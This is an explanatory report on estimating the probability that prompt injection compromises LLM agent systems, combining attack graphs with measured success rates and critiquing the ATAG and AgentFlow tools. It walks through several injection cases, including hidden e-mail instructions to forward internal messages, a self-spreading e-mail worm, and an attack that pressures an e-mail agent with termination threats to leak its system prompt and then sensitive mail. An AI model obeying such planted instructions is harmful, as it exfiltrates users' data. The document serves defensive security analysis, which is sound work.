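# Estimating the Risk of End-to-End Compromise in Agent Systems from Attack Graphs and Measured Prompt-Injection Rates

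## What the estimate is and how it is calculated

An agent system is software in which one or more large language models read material, choose a next step and carry it out through other programs, for instance by sending an e-mail or running code. Much of that material comes from strangers, so an attacker may be able to steer the system by planting text where a model will read it. An estimate of the risk of end-to-end compromise is a probability for the whole sequence of events, from the planted text to a particular harm. It is calculated from a map of how text and commands move through the system and test results for how often planted text succeeds in steering a model. Whether the two can be combined into a trustworthy number is still an open question. Most of the mathematics comes from engineers' earlier work on similar problems in machinery and ordinary computer networks.

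### Agents and injected instructions

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a typical agent runs. The model receives a system prompt written by the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about a plan. It then produces a tool call, which names a program (the tool) and gives the inputs for it. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the context, the text the model works from at each step, and the loop starts again. A tool can be as harmless as a calculator or as powerful as a shell, a command line that can run almost anything on a computer. Many agents also have a memory, which stores text from one task for use in later ones.

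Separators divide the system prompt, the user's request and the tool output, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model processes them all as a single sequence, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the developer's instructions over a stranger's. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material the model reads, to get the model to follow them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An e-mail contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the e-mail and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

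This is indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that one poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it, so indirect injection scales without further effort from the attacker. They also show that attacks often continue after the injection. They analysed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and divided attacks into seven stages, from the injection to the final harmful action. At least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages. Some left instructions in an agent's memory that reappeared in later sessions. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, made e-mail assistants copy it into outgoing messages, which spread it to the recipients' assistants.

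Developers can make successful prompt injections rarer but probably cannot eliminate them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case, though blocking in specific cases keeps improving. If that is right, the chance of a successful injection is never zero, so it is useful to know how large that chance is for a given system.

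### From a map to a rate

An agent graph is a directed graph of a system's outside sources, models, memory stores and tools, with an edge, drawn as an arrow, from one to another wherever the first can influence the second. A target is reachable if a path of arrows leads to it from a point the attacker controls. A computer can check this quickly by marking everything one arrow away from the attacker's starting point, then everything one arrow further on, until nothing new can be marked. *AgentLens* (2026) presents an auditing tool that applies this idea to agents. The tool traces paths from entry points such as uploaded files and retrieval queries to security-critical operations, ranks the paths, and has a language model write attack texts suited to the agent's workflow and safeguards.

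The answer to a reachability question is yes or no. A no is very valuable if the graph is complete, but a yes does not distinguish a model that obeys one in two planted instructions from a model that obeys one in ten thousand.

Security engineers also draw attack graphs, which show the steps an attacker can take and which steps must succeed before others become possible. These graphs have long been used in conventional network security. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) argues that systems built on language models need the same analysis, covering the entire attack path, because an injection may depend on the attacker first taking over an outside data source. *ATAG* (2025), a program for agent applications, multiplies risk scores along the paths of such a graph.

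Calculating the probability that an attack succeeds along a path requires a probability for each hop, meaning each edge the attack crosses, such as from one agent to the next. These probabilities are estimated from attack success rates measured in tests. An attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attack met a defined goal, and the choice of goal determines which hops the rate covers. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 account of tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing malicious instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The rate therefore already covers two hops, from the data to the model and from the model to the tool, so multiplying it by a separate rate for the tool would count the second hop twice.

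An edge rate is the estimated probability that an attack on a system in use crosses a given edge. Estimating it from a success rate measured in a test usually involves some guesswork.

End-to-end compromise is an attack that starts at an outside source and reaches the named harmful outcome. Researchers can measure it directly. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports separately how often an attack took over the agent that faces the outside world and how often it reached an agent with special privileges. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives success rates for 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, where four defences together cut injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The main reason to calculate the risk instead is that direct measurement has to start again whenever the system changes. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* covered three software frameworks, five ways of connecting the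 agents, three models, two workloads and two attack goals. Testing all 180 configurations 50 times each took 9,000 attacks, and the results still don't cover a fourth model. Edge rates that carried over from one system to another would save most of that work.

### Attacker, goal, attempts and period

The estimate is the probability of compromise for a given attacker, goal, number of attempts and period. If any of the four is missing, the probability has no definite meaning.

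The measured success rate depends heavily on the attacker. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack that specialists then developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The gap was wider in Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, which was tested on the same 40 coding scenarios against two versions of Shade, an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the newer one, which had longer and more varied training, in 90.93%. Anthropic regards the newer version as a stress test because it trained on the test scenarios, which a real attacker could rarely do. That is a fair point, but readers still have two rates for one model and no obvious way to choose a value between them.

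Attackers' goals also differ in how often they are achieved and how much damage they would do. CAISI found an average success rate of 57% over five malicious tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often, but stealing large amounts of the user's data worked much less often. Such a theft would do far more damage than sending one innocuous e-mail.

The same average rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The older Shade attacker failed against Opus 5 in more than 97% of its attempts, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, it broke 27 of the 40 at least once. Converting a probability per attempt into one for a period of a month or a year requires knowing how often the system encounters hostile text. Memory complicates this count because one planted instruction can take effect again in many later sessions.

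### Multiplying along a route

In this example, a company has a research agent that reads web pages and passes what it finds to two other agents, a planner and a coding agent. The planner can use a mail tool and the coding agent can use a shell. An attacker controls one web page, has one attempt, and succeeds if either tool carries out the attacker's command. The rates below are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

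| Hop | Route | Probability, given that the earlier hops succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to research agent | A and B | 0.10 |
| Research agent to planner | A | 0.40 |
| Planner to mail tool | A | 0.50 |
| Research agent to coding agent | B | 0.30 |
| Coding agent to shell | B | 0.50 |

The probability that an attack gets through a whole route follows from the chain rule:

P(all hops) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × ...

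Every factor after the first is a conditional rate, the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps of the same attack succeeded. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the multiplication rule for two events from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so multiplying both sides by the probability of B gives the probability of both. Repeating the derivation extends the rule to longer chains. The derivation doesn't assume independence, so the rule holds for any attack on any system, provided that the factors are conditional rates.

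Route A therefore has probability 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.020, and route B has 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.015.

Out of 1,000 attacks on route A, 100 compromise the research agent, 40 of those also compromise the planner, and 20 of those get the mail tool to send the attacker's message. The planner's conditional rate is 40 out of 100, or 0.40. Its marginal rate, the share of all attacks in which that step succeeds regardless of the other steps, is 40 out of 1,000, or 0.04. The mail tool's marginal rate is 0.02, which is also the rate of end-to-end compromise on this route. Multiplying the marginal rates would give 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.00008, which is too low by a factor of 250.

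The independence product multiplies the marginal success rates of the steps, which assumes that success at one step does not change the probability of success at the others. It matches the chain rule only when P(2 given 1) equals P(2), and likewise for every later step. This is an odd assumption for agent systems, since an attacker usually crosses one hop in order to make the next one possible.

Many tests produce a different kind of rate, because the tester gives malicious text directly to a model without attacking anything upstream. For the planner, such a rate could replace the 0.40 if the test text resembled what a compromised research agent would hand over. But the research agent could garble the instruction in a summary, or it could pass the instruction on intact, and the planner might then trust it more than text from a web page.

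### Allowing for a second route

The attacker needs only one route to work. Reliability engineers know this situation as a parallel system, one that keeps working as long as any of its components works. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* gives the formula: 1 minus the product of the components' failure probabilities. In the security version the attacker's routes take the place of the components, and a route "works" when the attack gets through:

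P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × ...

This rule has its own independence condition. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* defines components as independent when knowing that one has failed gives no information about whether another has. The text calls this a modelling assumption, so it needs justification in each case.

With the two route probabilities from the example, the formula gives 1 − 0.980 × 0.985 = 0.0347. But the condition plainly fails here, because both routes begin with the same hop. If the research agent resists, both are dead. The remedy is to take the shared hop out and apply the formula only to what comes after it. Once the research agent has given way, the rest of route A succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and the rest of route B with probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so they fail with probabilities 0.80 and 0.85. The result is

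0.10 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.85) = 0.032.

Treating the routes as independent gives an answer about 8% too high, which matters little when the rates themselves are so rough. In a larger system the error can be serious. Suppose that ten routes led on from the research agent, each with a 0.50 probability of success once the attacker was past that agent. Treating them as independent would give a probability of 0.40 that at least one succeeds, although the true probability cannot exceed 0.10, the chance of getting past the research agent.

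The 0.032 estimate still assumes that routes A and B are independent once the research agent is compromised. Without that assumption, the same rates allow any value from 0.020, if route B succeeds only when route A does, to 0.035, if the two never succeed together. Such ranges are accepted in reliability work. A textbook chapter from UT Austin gives bounds alongside exact methods because bounds are often much easier to compute.

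Repeated attempts are also alternative routes, so the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that each one succeeds. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so an attacker who has failed fourteen times is probably facing a hard one.

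### Where the calculation can go wrong

The arithmetic is the easy part. Five things can spoil the answer, and they call for different remedies.

The graph may be missing edges, and the estimate leaves out any path that depends on them, however dangerous. If the research agent and the coding agent in the example also shared a memory store, text from the web page could reach the shell by a third route, and 0.032 would be too low. Missing components also distort the estimate. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but a safety classifier had diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A graph with a single box for "Fable 5.1" would assign the 9.26% rate to the wrong model.

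Measured rates can also be unrepresentative. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 use automated search to find effective texts, but defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on hand-written templates, which Wang and colleagues believe creates a "false sense of security". More test data may not help, because a large collection of successful attacks can be the same attack repeated many times, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A rate from a thousand such attempts looks precise but may reflect the model's response to a single trick.

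The factor of 250 above came from using marginal rates as conditional ones. The mistake is easy to make because both are percentages of attempts, but the denominator of a marginal rate is all trials, while that of a conditional rate is only the trials in which the earlier hops succeeded. A published table of success rates by stage is of little use for the chain rule until the reader knows which denominator was used.

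Dependence between components is harder to see. Two agents that run on the same model may well fall for the same text, an example of co-failure, where two components fail on the same input or task. *Product Rule*, a reliability guide from the software company PTC, explains that when failures tend to occur together, assuming independence gives too low a reliability for items in series, all of which must work, and too high a reliability for redundant items, any one of which is enough. For attacks, this means that multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent tends to understate the danger of a single long route, while the formula for alternative routes overstates what an extra route adds.

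The same caution applies to layers of defence. Anthropic combines a detector that inspects incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and writes that the two "fail independently" because they act at different points. Acting at different points does not guarantee independence, since a well-disguised instruction might get past both. Anthropic also tested the layers together, and no attack got through both to Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That joint test is better evidence than the product of two separate rates.

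Lastly, the estimate may not have been checked against outcomes. A method is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 3% of the attacks to which it assigns a 3% probability should succeed. No published study appears to have measured the hops of an agent system separately, calculated the end-to-end probability of a successful injection, and then attacked the assembled system to test the estimate. Such a test would need many attacks. If the true probability in the example were 0.032, a series of 50 attempts would produce no successes about one time in five.

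## ATAG: an attack graph for agent applications with published success rates

The nearest published equivalent of this calculation is *ATAG*, a program that Parth Gandhi, David Tayouri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University first described in June 2025. It draws an attack graph for an application with several agents, looks up published attack success rates for the models behind those agents, and multiplies numbers along each path to get a risk score. The researchers tried it on a trip planner and an e-mail responder. Each case study tests whether the program can find an attack that the researchers already knew about, but doesn't test the risk scores. The scoring rule is explicit enough to check by hand, and in the e-mail responder it counts one prompt injection four times.

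### Facts and rules in MulVAL

ATAG extends MulVAL, an open-source tool from 2005 that draws attack graphs for ordinary computer networks. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains how MulVAL works. The user describes the network as a list of facts in Datalog, a simple logic language. One fact might be that a server runs a certain program, and another that the program has a known flaw. Rules of the form "P0 if P1 and P2 and ... and Pn" describe what an attacker could do. The conclusion P0 holds whenever conditions P1 through Pn all hold. Conditions can contain variables, so a single rule can cover every server on the list.

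The conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another, so single moves can join into a long attack. For example, if one rule concludes that the attacker controls the web server, another might combine that with a network connection to conclude that the attacker can read the database. MulVAL derives everything that follows from the facts, and its record of the rules it used becomes the attack graph. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) points out that later work on such graphs stores only the dependencies between facts and conclusions, which avoids listing every state that the whole network could be in.

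MulVAL's conclusions, which security engineers call goals, carry no probabilities here. The facts and rules either imply a goal or they don't. The Ben-Gurion researchers therefore had to write facts and rules suited to agents and attach numbers to the resulting graph.

Their facts record which agent receives the user's request, which agent produces the final output, which agents pass data to which, and which can reach the internet or a mail server. Other facts identify the model each agent runs on and any guardrail the agent lacks, such as input sanitisation, which filters incoming text. The remaining facts record which models are vulnerable to which attacks. The program takes these from a database the researchers compiled for the purpose.

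### Where the success rates come from

The June 2025 version of the database holds 44 records on 37 language model versions. The researchers took the records from three papers and from attacks they carried out themselves. Each record names an attack procedure and a model version, and gives details such as the tools the model could use, the severity of the attack and its success rate. The database's documentation, *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, defines the success rate as the rate the source reported, if any.

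Record 25, one of the more complete records, covers Phantom, an attack that plants a single malicious file among the documents a model searches. It lists a success rate of 64% against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Record 30 covers an attack that makes GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reveal its system prompt. The researchers carried out this attack on their own e-mail responder, but the record lists the success rate only as "NA".

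The coverage is thin. Each record covers one attack on one model version, and there are 44 records for 37 versions, so at least 30 versions have only one record.

### The trip planner

The trip planner runs three agents in sequence, all on GPT-4o-mini. A city-selection agent reads the user's request and extracts the destination, dates and interests. A research agent then collects information from the web, and an itinerary agent turns it into a plan.

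The attacker first inserts an instruction into the user's request, telling the application to favour a certain travel blog. The research agent visits the blog, where text invisible to a human reader recommends a bar at a location the attacker has chosen. The itinerary agent adds the bar to the plan, and the traveller goes there.

Three rules reproduce the attack:

1. The city-selection agent is open to prompt injection if it takes in the user's request, its model is vulnerable to malicious links, and it lacks input sanitisation.
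2. The research agent is open to "excessive agency", meaning that it can go beyond its task, if an agent open to prompt injection feeds it, its model is vulnerable to malicious outside interactions, and it can reach the internet.
3. The itinerary agent is open to misinformation if it produces the final output, an agent open to excessive agency feeds it, and its model is vulnerable to malicious retrieved content.

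All the conditions of rule 1 are facts about the application, so MulVAL can apply the rule first. Rule 1's conclusion supplies the missing condition of rule 2, and rule 2's conclusion supplies the missing condition of rule 3. Deleting a single fact, such as the research agent's internet access, breaks this chain and removes misinformation from the graph.

The graph begins with the malicious instruction already inside the user's request. The description of the attack doesn't explain how an attacker would get it there, though one way might be to persuade the user to paste in some text. An end-to-end estimate would need another hop for this step, with its own success rate.

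### The scoring rule

The program scores an attack path by working forward from the entry point:

- A vulnerability fact has a score equal to its attack success rate.
- A rule's incoming score is the product of the scores of all the vulnerability facts and earlier goals that feed into it.
- A goal's score is the incoming score multiplied by a score for the rule itself, which the program reads from a file. Where several rules lead to the same goal, it takes the highest.
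- The score of the final goal is the score of the whole path. The program ranks paths by these scores.

For the trip planner, the path score is a simple product in which each rate appears once, because the agents are connected in a line. If the rule scores are all 1 and the three vulnerabilities each have a success rate of 0.5, the path scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This follows the chain rule of probability if the rates for the research and itinerary agents are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

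Taking the highest score at a junction ignores the other routes' contribution. In the earlier two-route example, it would give 0.020 instead of the full calculation's 0.032. If the route probabilities are right, the highest of them can't exceed the probability that at least one route works, so this shortcut can make the score too low but not too high. There are better ways to combine overlapping routes in research on ordinary network attack graphs. The shortcut doesn't affect either case study, because the published rules contain only one way to reach each goal.

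### The e-mail responder and the fourfold count

In the more complicated e-mail responder, an orchestrator receives a request such as "Handle today's emails" and delegates the work to four other agents. A fetcher retrieves the messages, a categoriser and a prioritiser label them, and a drafter writes and sends the replies. The agents again all run on GPT-4o-mini.

The attacker first sends test messages. Some get replies and others don't, which suggests that the application filters its mail. The attacker then sends a message that threatens the agent with termination and demands its system prompt and configuration. The categoriser adds these to its output, and the drafter, which is instructed not to alter what it receives, e-mails them to the attacker. The attacker uses them to write another message, disguised as an urgent work task, that asks for a list of recent e-mails with words like "Sensitive"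 or "Confidential" in the subject line, including the first 50 characters of each. The drafter searches the mailbox and sends the list.

Six rules lead to this theft. Each letter in the table stands for the step's own factor, which is the vulnerability's success rate multiplied by the rule's score.

| Goal | Agent | Earlier goals it requires | Score under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Orchestrator | None | p |
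| Malicious mail fetch | Fetcher | Prompt injection | p × f |
| Stressful manipulation | Categoriser | Malicious mail fetch | p × f × s |
| Miscategorisation | Categoriser | Malicious mail fetch | p × f × c |
| Instruction leakage | Drafter | Prompt injection, stressful manipulation | p² × f × s × i |
| Data leakage | Drafter | Prompt injection, miscategorisation, instruction leakage | p⁴ × f² × s × c × i × d |

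Data leakage contributes one p because it requires the prompt injection directly. Miscategorisation contributes another because it depends on the mail fetch, which depends on the injection. Instruction leakage contributes two, one directly and one through the stressful manipulation. The total is four p's, although the graph contains only one prompt injection.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and every other step always works. Out of 1,000 attacks, 500 get past the orchestrator, and all 500 leak data. The true probability is 0.5, but the score is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, which is eight times too low. The score also includes the fetcher's factor, f, twice, so if f were also 0.5, the score would be sixteen times too low.

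The mistake comes from multiplying numbers along a graph built for logic. MulVAL can list the prompt injection as a condition wherever a rule needs it without affecting the conclusion, because "A and A" means the same as "A". But once the conditions have numbers, every repetition lowers the score, because p × p is smaller than p unless p is 0 or 1.

The score multiplies by p four times instead of once, so it is too low by a factor of 1/p³. That factor is about 1.4 when p is 0.9, but 1,000 when p is 0.1. The error is therefore largest for models that resist injection well, which developers are trying to make all their models do.

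Some of the repetition may be justified. The attacker sends one message to extract the system prompt and another to steal the data, so the attack arguably needs two successful injections. If they were independent, the right factor would be p², or 0.25 in the example, and the score would be four times too low. If an orchestrator that followed the first message always followed the second, the factor would be p and the score would again be eight times too low. The right factor is probably between p² and p, but the graph has a single node for the injection and cannot distinguish these cases.

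It is also doubtful that the attack needs the orchestrator to obey the attacker. The hostile text arrives in an e-mail, which the fetcher retrieves after the orchestrator has delegated the task, and the orchestrator never obeys the attacker in the description of the attack. If that step is unnecessary, p should not be counted even once. The rules also make stealing the system prompt a condition for stealing the data, although an attacker could skip the reconnaissance and try only the second message. Better arithmetic would not fix either of these problems with the graph.

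The program could easily avoid the double counting here by tracing the final goal back to the separate steps beneath it and multiplying each step's factor once, instead of multiplying the scores of intermediate goals. This gives p × f × s × c × i × d. The method works when the attack needs every step and each step happens once, but the factors would still have to be conditional rates.

*ATAG* calls its results risk scores and uses them to rank paths. A ranking can be correct even when the scores are quite inaccurate, but this error can change the order because it affects some paths more than others. The trip planner's path has no repeated factors, while the e-mail responder's has several. If p is 0.5 and the other steps are certain to succeed, the data leakage would rank below an unrelated one-step attack with a success rate of 0.1, despite being five times as likely to succeed.

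### What the borrowed rates measure

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the scores would depend on success rates from quite different situations. Two of the three papers behind the database are about jailbreaks, in which a user writes a prompt designed to make a model break its own safety rules. The third, the Phantom paper, is about poisoned document collections. Neither situation is the same as an agent accepting instructions from another agent.

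The example record in the database's documentation gives a success rate of about 95% for a jailbreak in which the attacker can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. The attacker tries random changes to the end of the prompt, possibly restarting several times, until a chosen output becomes likely. Someone who e-mails a company's assistant cannot see those probabilities, so using the 95% for that attacker would probably make the estimate far too high. Double counting makes the estimate too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

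The case studies need seven success rates for GPT-4o-mini, three for the trip planner and four for the e-mail responder. The database has no rate for one of these, the extraction of the system prompt, and the description of the scoring rule doesn't cover how the program handles a missing rate. The paper provides the formula and the graphs, but neither case study reports a score for its path.

The program looks up vulnerabilities by model, so when every agent uses GPT-4o-mini, they all get the same rates, whatever their instructions and whatever text reaches them. In the e-mail responder, one vulnerability, "context ignoring", supplies the success rate for the prompt injection, the malicious mail fetch and the miscategorisation. With the rule scores at 1, that rate enters the data-leakage score seven times, four times through p, twice through f and once through c. Three of these uses are justified,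 since three different agents have to fail. But those failures may not be independent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, that shared models can produce correlated behaviour.

In these rules, a guardrail is either absent or perfect. The orchestrator is open to prompt injection only if it lacks input sanitisation, so adding any filter removes the injection from the graph, along with everything that depends on it. Real filters are rarely perfect. In the six-agent system described earlier, four defences together still let 4.2% of injections through. A company that relied on the graph could install a weak filter and conclude that it had eliminated the attack.

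The program also gives each agent a separate risk score, which is the success rate multiplied by an estimate of the damage that a compromise could do, based on how many interactions the agent has with others. This number is easy to compute, and an agent with many connections can spread an attack widely, but it is a poor measure of what an agent can do. In the researchers' list of channels for the e-mail responder, the categoriser takes part in four and the drafter in three. Because all the agents have the same success rates, counting those channels would rank the categoriser as the greater risk, although the drafter is the one that searches the mailbox and sends the stolen data.

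### Comparison with measured results

The June 2025 version of *ATAG* does not compare any score with a measured end-to-end success rate. The researchers describe their attacks as demonstrations and do not report the number of attempts or successes. They conclude that the program captured every vulnerability and attack path they demonstrated. This is evidence that MulVAL can express such attacks, which was not obvious in advance. It is only weak evidence that the program would find other attacks, because the researchers wrote the rules with these two scenarios in mind. Goal names such as "malicious mail fetch" show how closely the rules follow the scenarios. A harder test would have one team write the rules and another devise the attacks.

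Testing the scores would have taken little extra work. The e-mail responder was already running, so the researchers could have sent the hostile messages a few hundred times and logged which agents were compromised on each attempt. They could then have calculated the conditional rate for every step and compared these with the end-to-end rate.

AsiaCCS's *Full Program* (2026) lists a presentation of the paper on 3 June 2026. The abstract of the published version covers three applications instead of two, but otherwise describes the same method and the same kind of evidence, that ATAG can generate graphs of sophisticated attacks. It mentions no measured success rates.

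Later papers have focused more on ATAG's graphs than on its scores. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) presents ATAG as a way to automate the discovery of multi-step attack paths. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) cites ATAG as related work and keeps MulVAL's reasoning engine unchanged. That paper is about language models that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses.

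Other researchers are trying to reduce the manual work. MulVAL can only reason from facts and rules already in structured form, and experts have traditionally written the rules by hand. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes a system that reads reports of real attacks, extracts what each step required and achieved, and turns the results into Datalog-style rules. These rules would at least not come from the people who designed the test.

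The facts also have to be right, down to the exact spelling of each name. The published rule for data leakage refers to a vulnerability named "Sensitive_Information_Exfiltration", while the list of facts for the e-mail responder has "Sensitive_Info_Exfiltration". Datalog treats these as two unrelated names, so running the listings as printed would not find the data leakage. The researchers' own graph does contain it, so they probably shortened the name only to fit the page. In a working system, the same mismatch would remove a real attack path without any error message.

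## AgentFlow: finding the paths in an agent program's code

People have to write ATAG's facts by hand, but *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds the agent graph directly from source code. AgentFlow assigns no probabilities and launches no attacks, so it tests only the graph, which is the first part of the calculation. Nearly all the paths it reports seem to exist, but it misses some, and leaving out a real path makes an estimate worse than including a false one does.

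### Nodes and edges

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made parts. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a developer can give an agent a mail tool by adding the tool's name to a list. The developer's code doesn't have to call the tool, because the framework does so when the model outputs a call to it. An analysis that follows only function calls and variables could miss the connection between the agent and the mail tool. AgentFlow has a catalogue of 143 constructs like this list, drawn from five frameworks. It finds them in a program's code, traces each name to its definition, and translates the result into the same kind of graph for every framework.

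The nodes are agents, prompts, models, memory stores, tools and control policies, such as a rule that a person must approve every e-mail. Three kinds of edge connect them:

- Structural edges record which parts belong together, such as an agent and its model. They have no direction, so they cannot show what influences what.
- Control-flow edges point from an agent to a tool it may use or another agent it may hand the task to.
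- Data-flow edges show where text can go. It can pass from a prompt to an agent, from one agent to another, into a tool's arguments (the inputs the agent fills in), back from the tool as a result, or in and out of memory.

In one AgentFlow example, a research agent can search the web and hand its task to an operations agent, which can send e-mail. A control-flow edge runs from the research agent to the search tool, and none leaves the search tool. But text from a poisoned web page can reach the research agent along the data-flow edge that returns the search results. A graph with only control-flow edges would omit this path, and the page would seem harmless.

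### The prompt-to-tool query

AgentFlow searches this graph for a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool that together meet three conditions:

1. A path of data-flow edges leads from the prompt to the agent, possibly through other agents or a memory store.
2. A path of control-flow edges leads from the agent to the tool, so the framework could run it.
3. A data-flow edge leads directly from the agent into the tool's arguments.

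In the example, the research agent's prompt can influence the operations agent through the handoff. The operations agent can use the mail tool and fills in the tool's arguments, so the query reports that agent. The research agent can also reach the mail tool by handing over its task, but it fails the third condition because it doesn't fill in the arguments itself.

The third condition excludes tools that planted text could trigger but whose arguments it could not change. This is reasonable for a mail tool, where the harm depends on what the message says and who receives it, but it would be a mistake for a tool that takes no arguments and deletes a whole folder.

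The query starts from prompts, whereas an indirect injection arrives in a tool's result, such as the text of a web page. A report therefore shows that a prompt can steer a sensitive tool, but not that text from an outsider can reach the agent. The graph already contains edges from tools back to agents, so a modified query could start from those edges.

The example's mail tool requires a person's approval. AgentFlow keeps the approval policy as a node on the path, so the tool still counts as reachable. This suits a probability estimate because the approval becomes one more hop, with a rate measuring how often people approve an attacker's request. The checker in *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes every approval node and tests whether the sensitive tool is still reachable. If it is, some path to the tool avoids human approval.

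### The evaluation

Wang, Hou and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub. It took a median of 14 seconds per program and reported prompt-to-tool risks in 238 of them, or 4.4%. The most common sensitive action was sending data outside the program, which appeared in 129 programs. The agent could run commands or code in 41 programs.

Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the reports against the source code and judged 73 correct. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a valid path to a tool that AgentFlow had wrongly classed as dangerous. Thirteen of those tools only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. The relevant figure for the attack graph is therefore the 98 reports out of 100 that described a path that exists.

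Whether those 25 tools are harmless depends on the attacker's goal. A tool that only reads a database can't destroy anything, but an attacker could use it to steal the data.

The researchers also checked 100 agents that had sensitive tools but that AgentFlow had not reported. They found nine missed risks, mostly where developers had written their own wrappers around commands or attached tools while the program was running. The share of all risks that AgentFlow misses also depends on how many such agents it leaves unreported. If there were ten for every reported agent, then at the rates in the two samples, 100 reports would include 73 real risks and the 1,000 unreported agents would include about 90, so AgentFlow would miss more than half of the risks.

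In a comparison on 60 programs, AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per program, while two older tools found medians of at most four nodes and two edges. The extra edges are useful only if they are real, and the researchers don't report what share of AgentFlow's edges are correct.

### How errors in the graph change the estimate

In the earlier example of a research agent, a planner and a coding agent, the probability of compromise was 0.032. If the analysis missed the edge from the research agent to the coding agent, the estimate would fall to 0.020. If it missed the edge from the web page to the research agent, the estimate would be zero. The calculation treats every missing edge as having a probability of zero, and a reader can't tell from the result that an edge is missing. More tests of the remaining hops would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

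A spurious edge makes the estimate too high. If the research agent never passed anything to the coding agent, the true probability would be 0.020, but an estimate that used another system's rate for that edge would still be 0.032. A tester who measured the edge on the system itself would find that no attack crossed it. Testing can therefore correct a spurious edge, but it is unlikely to correct a missing one, because nobody measures a hop that isn't on the graph.

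Marking doubtful edges as unknown would be more honest. If nobody knew whether the research agent could influence the coding agent, the probability of crossing that edge could be anything from 0 to 1, and the estimate would range from 0.020 to 0.060. That range is wide, but the developer could at least see which connection to investigate.

Such doubt may be common. AgentSecGraph, the program presented in Cui's *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), works backwards from sensitive operations in the code to find inputs that may influence them. It examined 23,866 operations and found evidence of such an input for 41%. For the rest, there may be no influence, or the program may have failed to trace it, for instance because it analyzes JavaScript and TypeScript less thoroughly than Python. Setting all the remaining edges to zero would treat operations as safe even where the program had missed an influence.

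A path that exists may still be well defended. Cui also compiled 22 sensitive behaviours with evidence from reproduction. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure, but guards protected the other 20 under the conditions tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so they don't give a general rate. AgentSecGraph found possible guards for 13% of all operations, though finding a guard in the code doesn't show that it works.

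### Edges that the code does not show

Some connections do not appear in the source code, so better code analysis would not find them. Others are in the code but outside the part that AgentFlow analyses.

AgentFlow can find some paths through shared memory but may miss others. When two agents in one program use the same memory object, AgentFlow draws a path from the first agent through the memory to the second. But it could easily miss the path created when one agent's tool saves a file that another agent's tool later opens, because it doesn't analyse what happens inside tools. It could also miss a path between two separate programs that use the same database, because neither program's code has to mention the other.

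Tools can also appear after the program starts. Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a server can add, remove or change tools during a session and notify the agent's software, which then fetches the new list. For instance, some tools may appear only after the user grants a permission.

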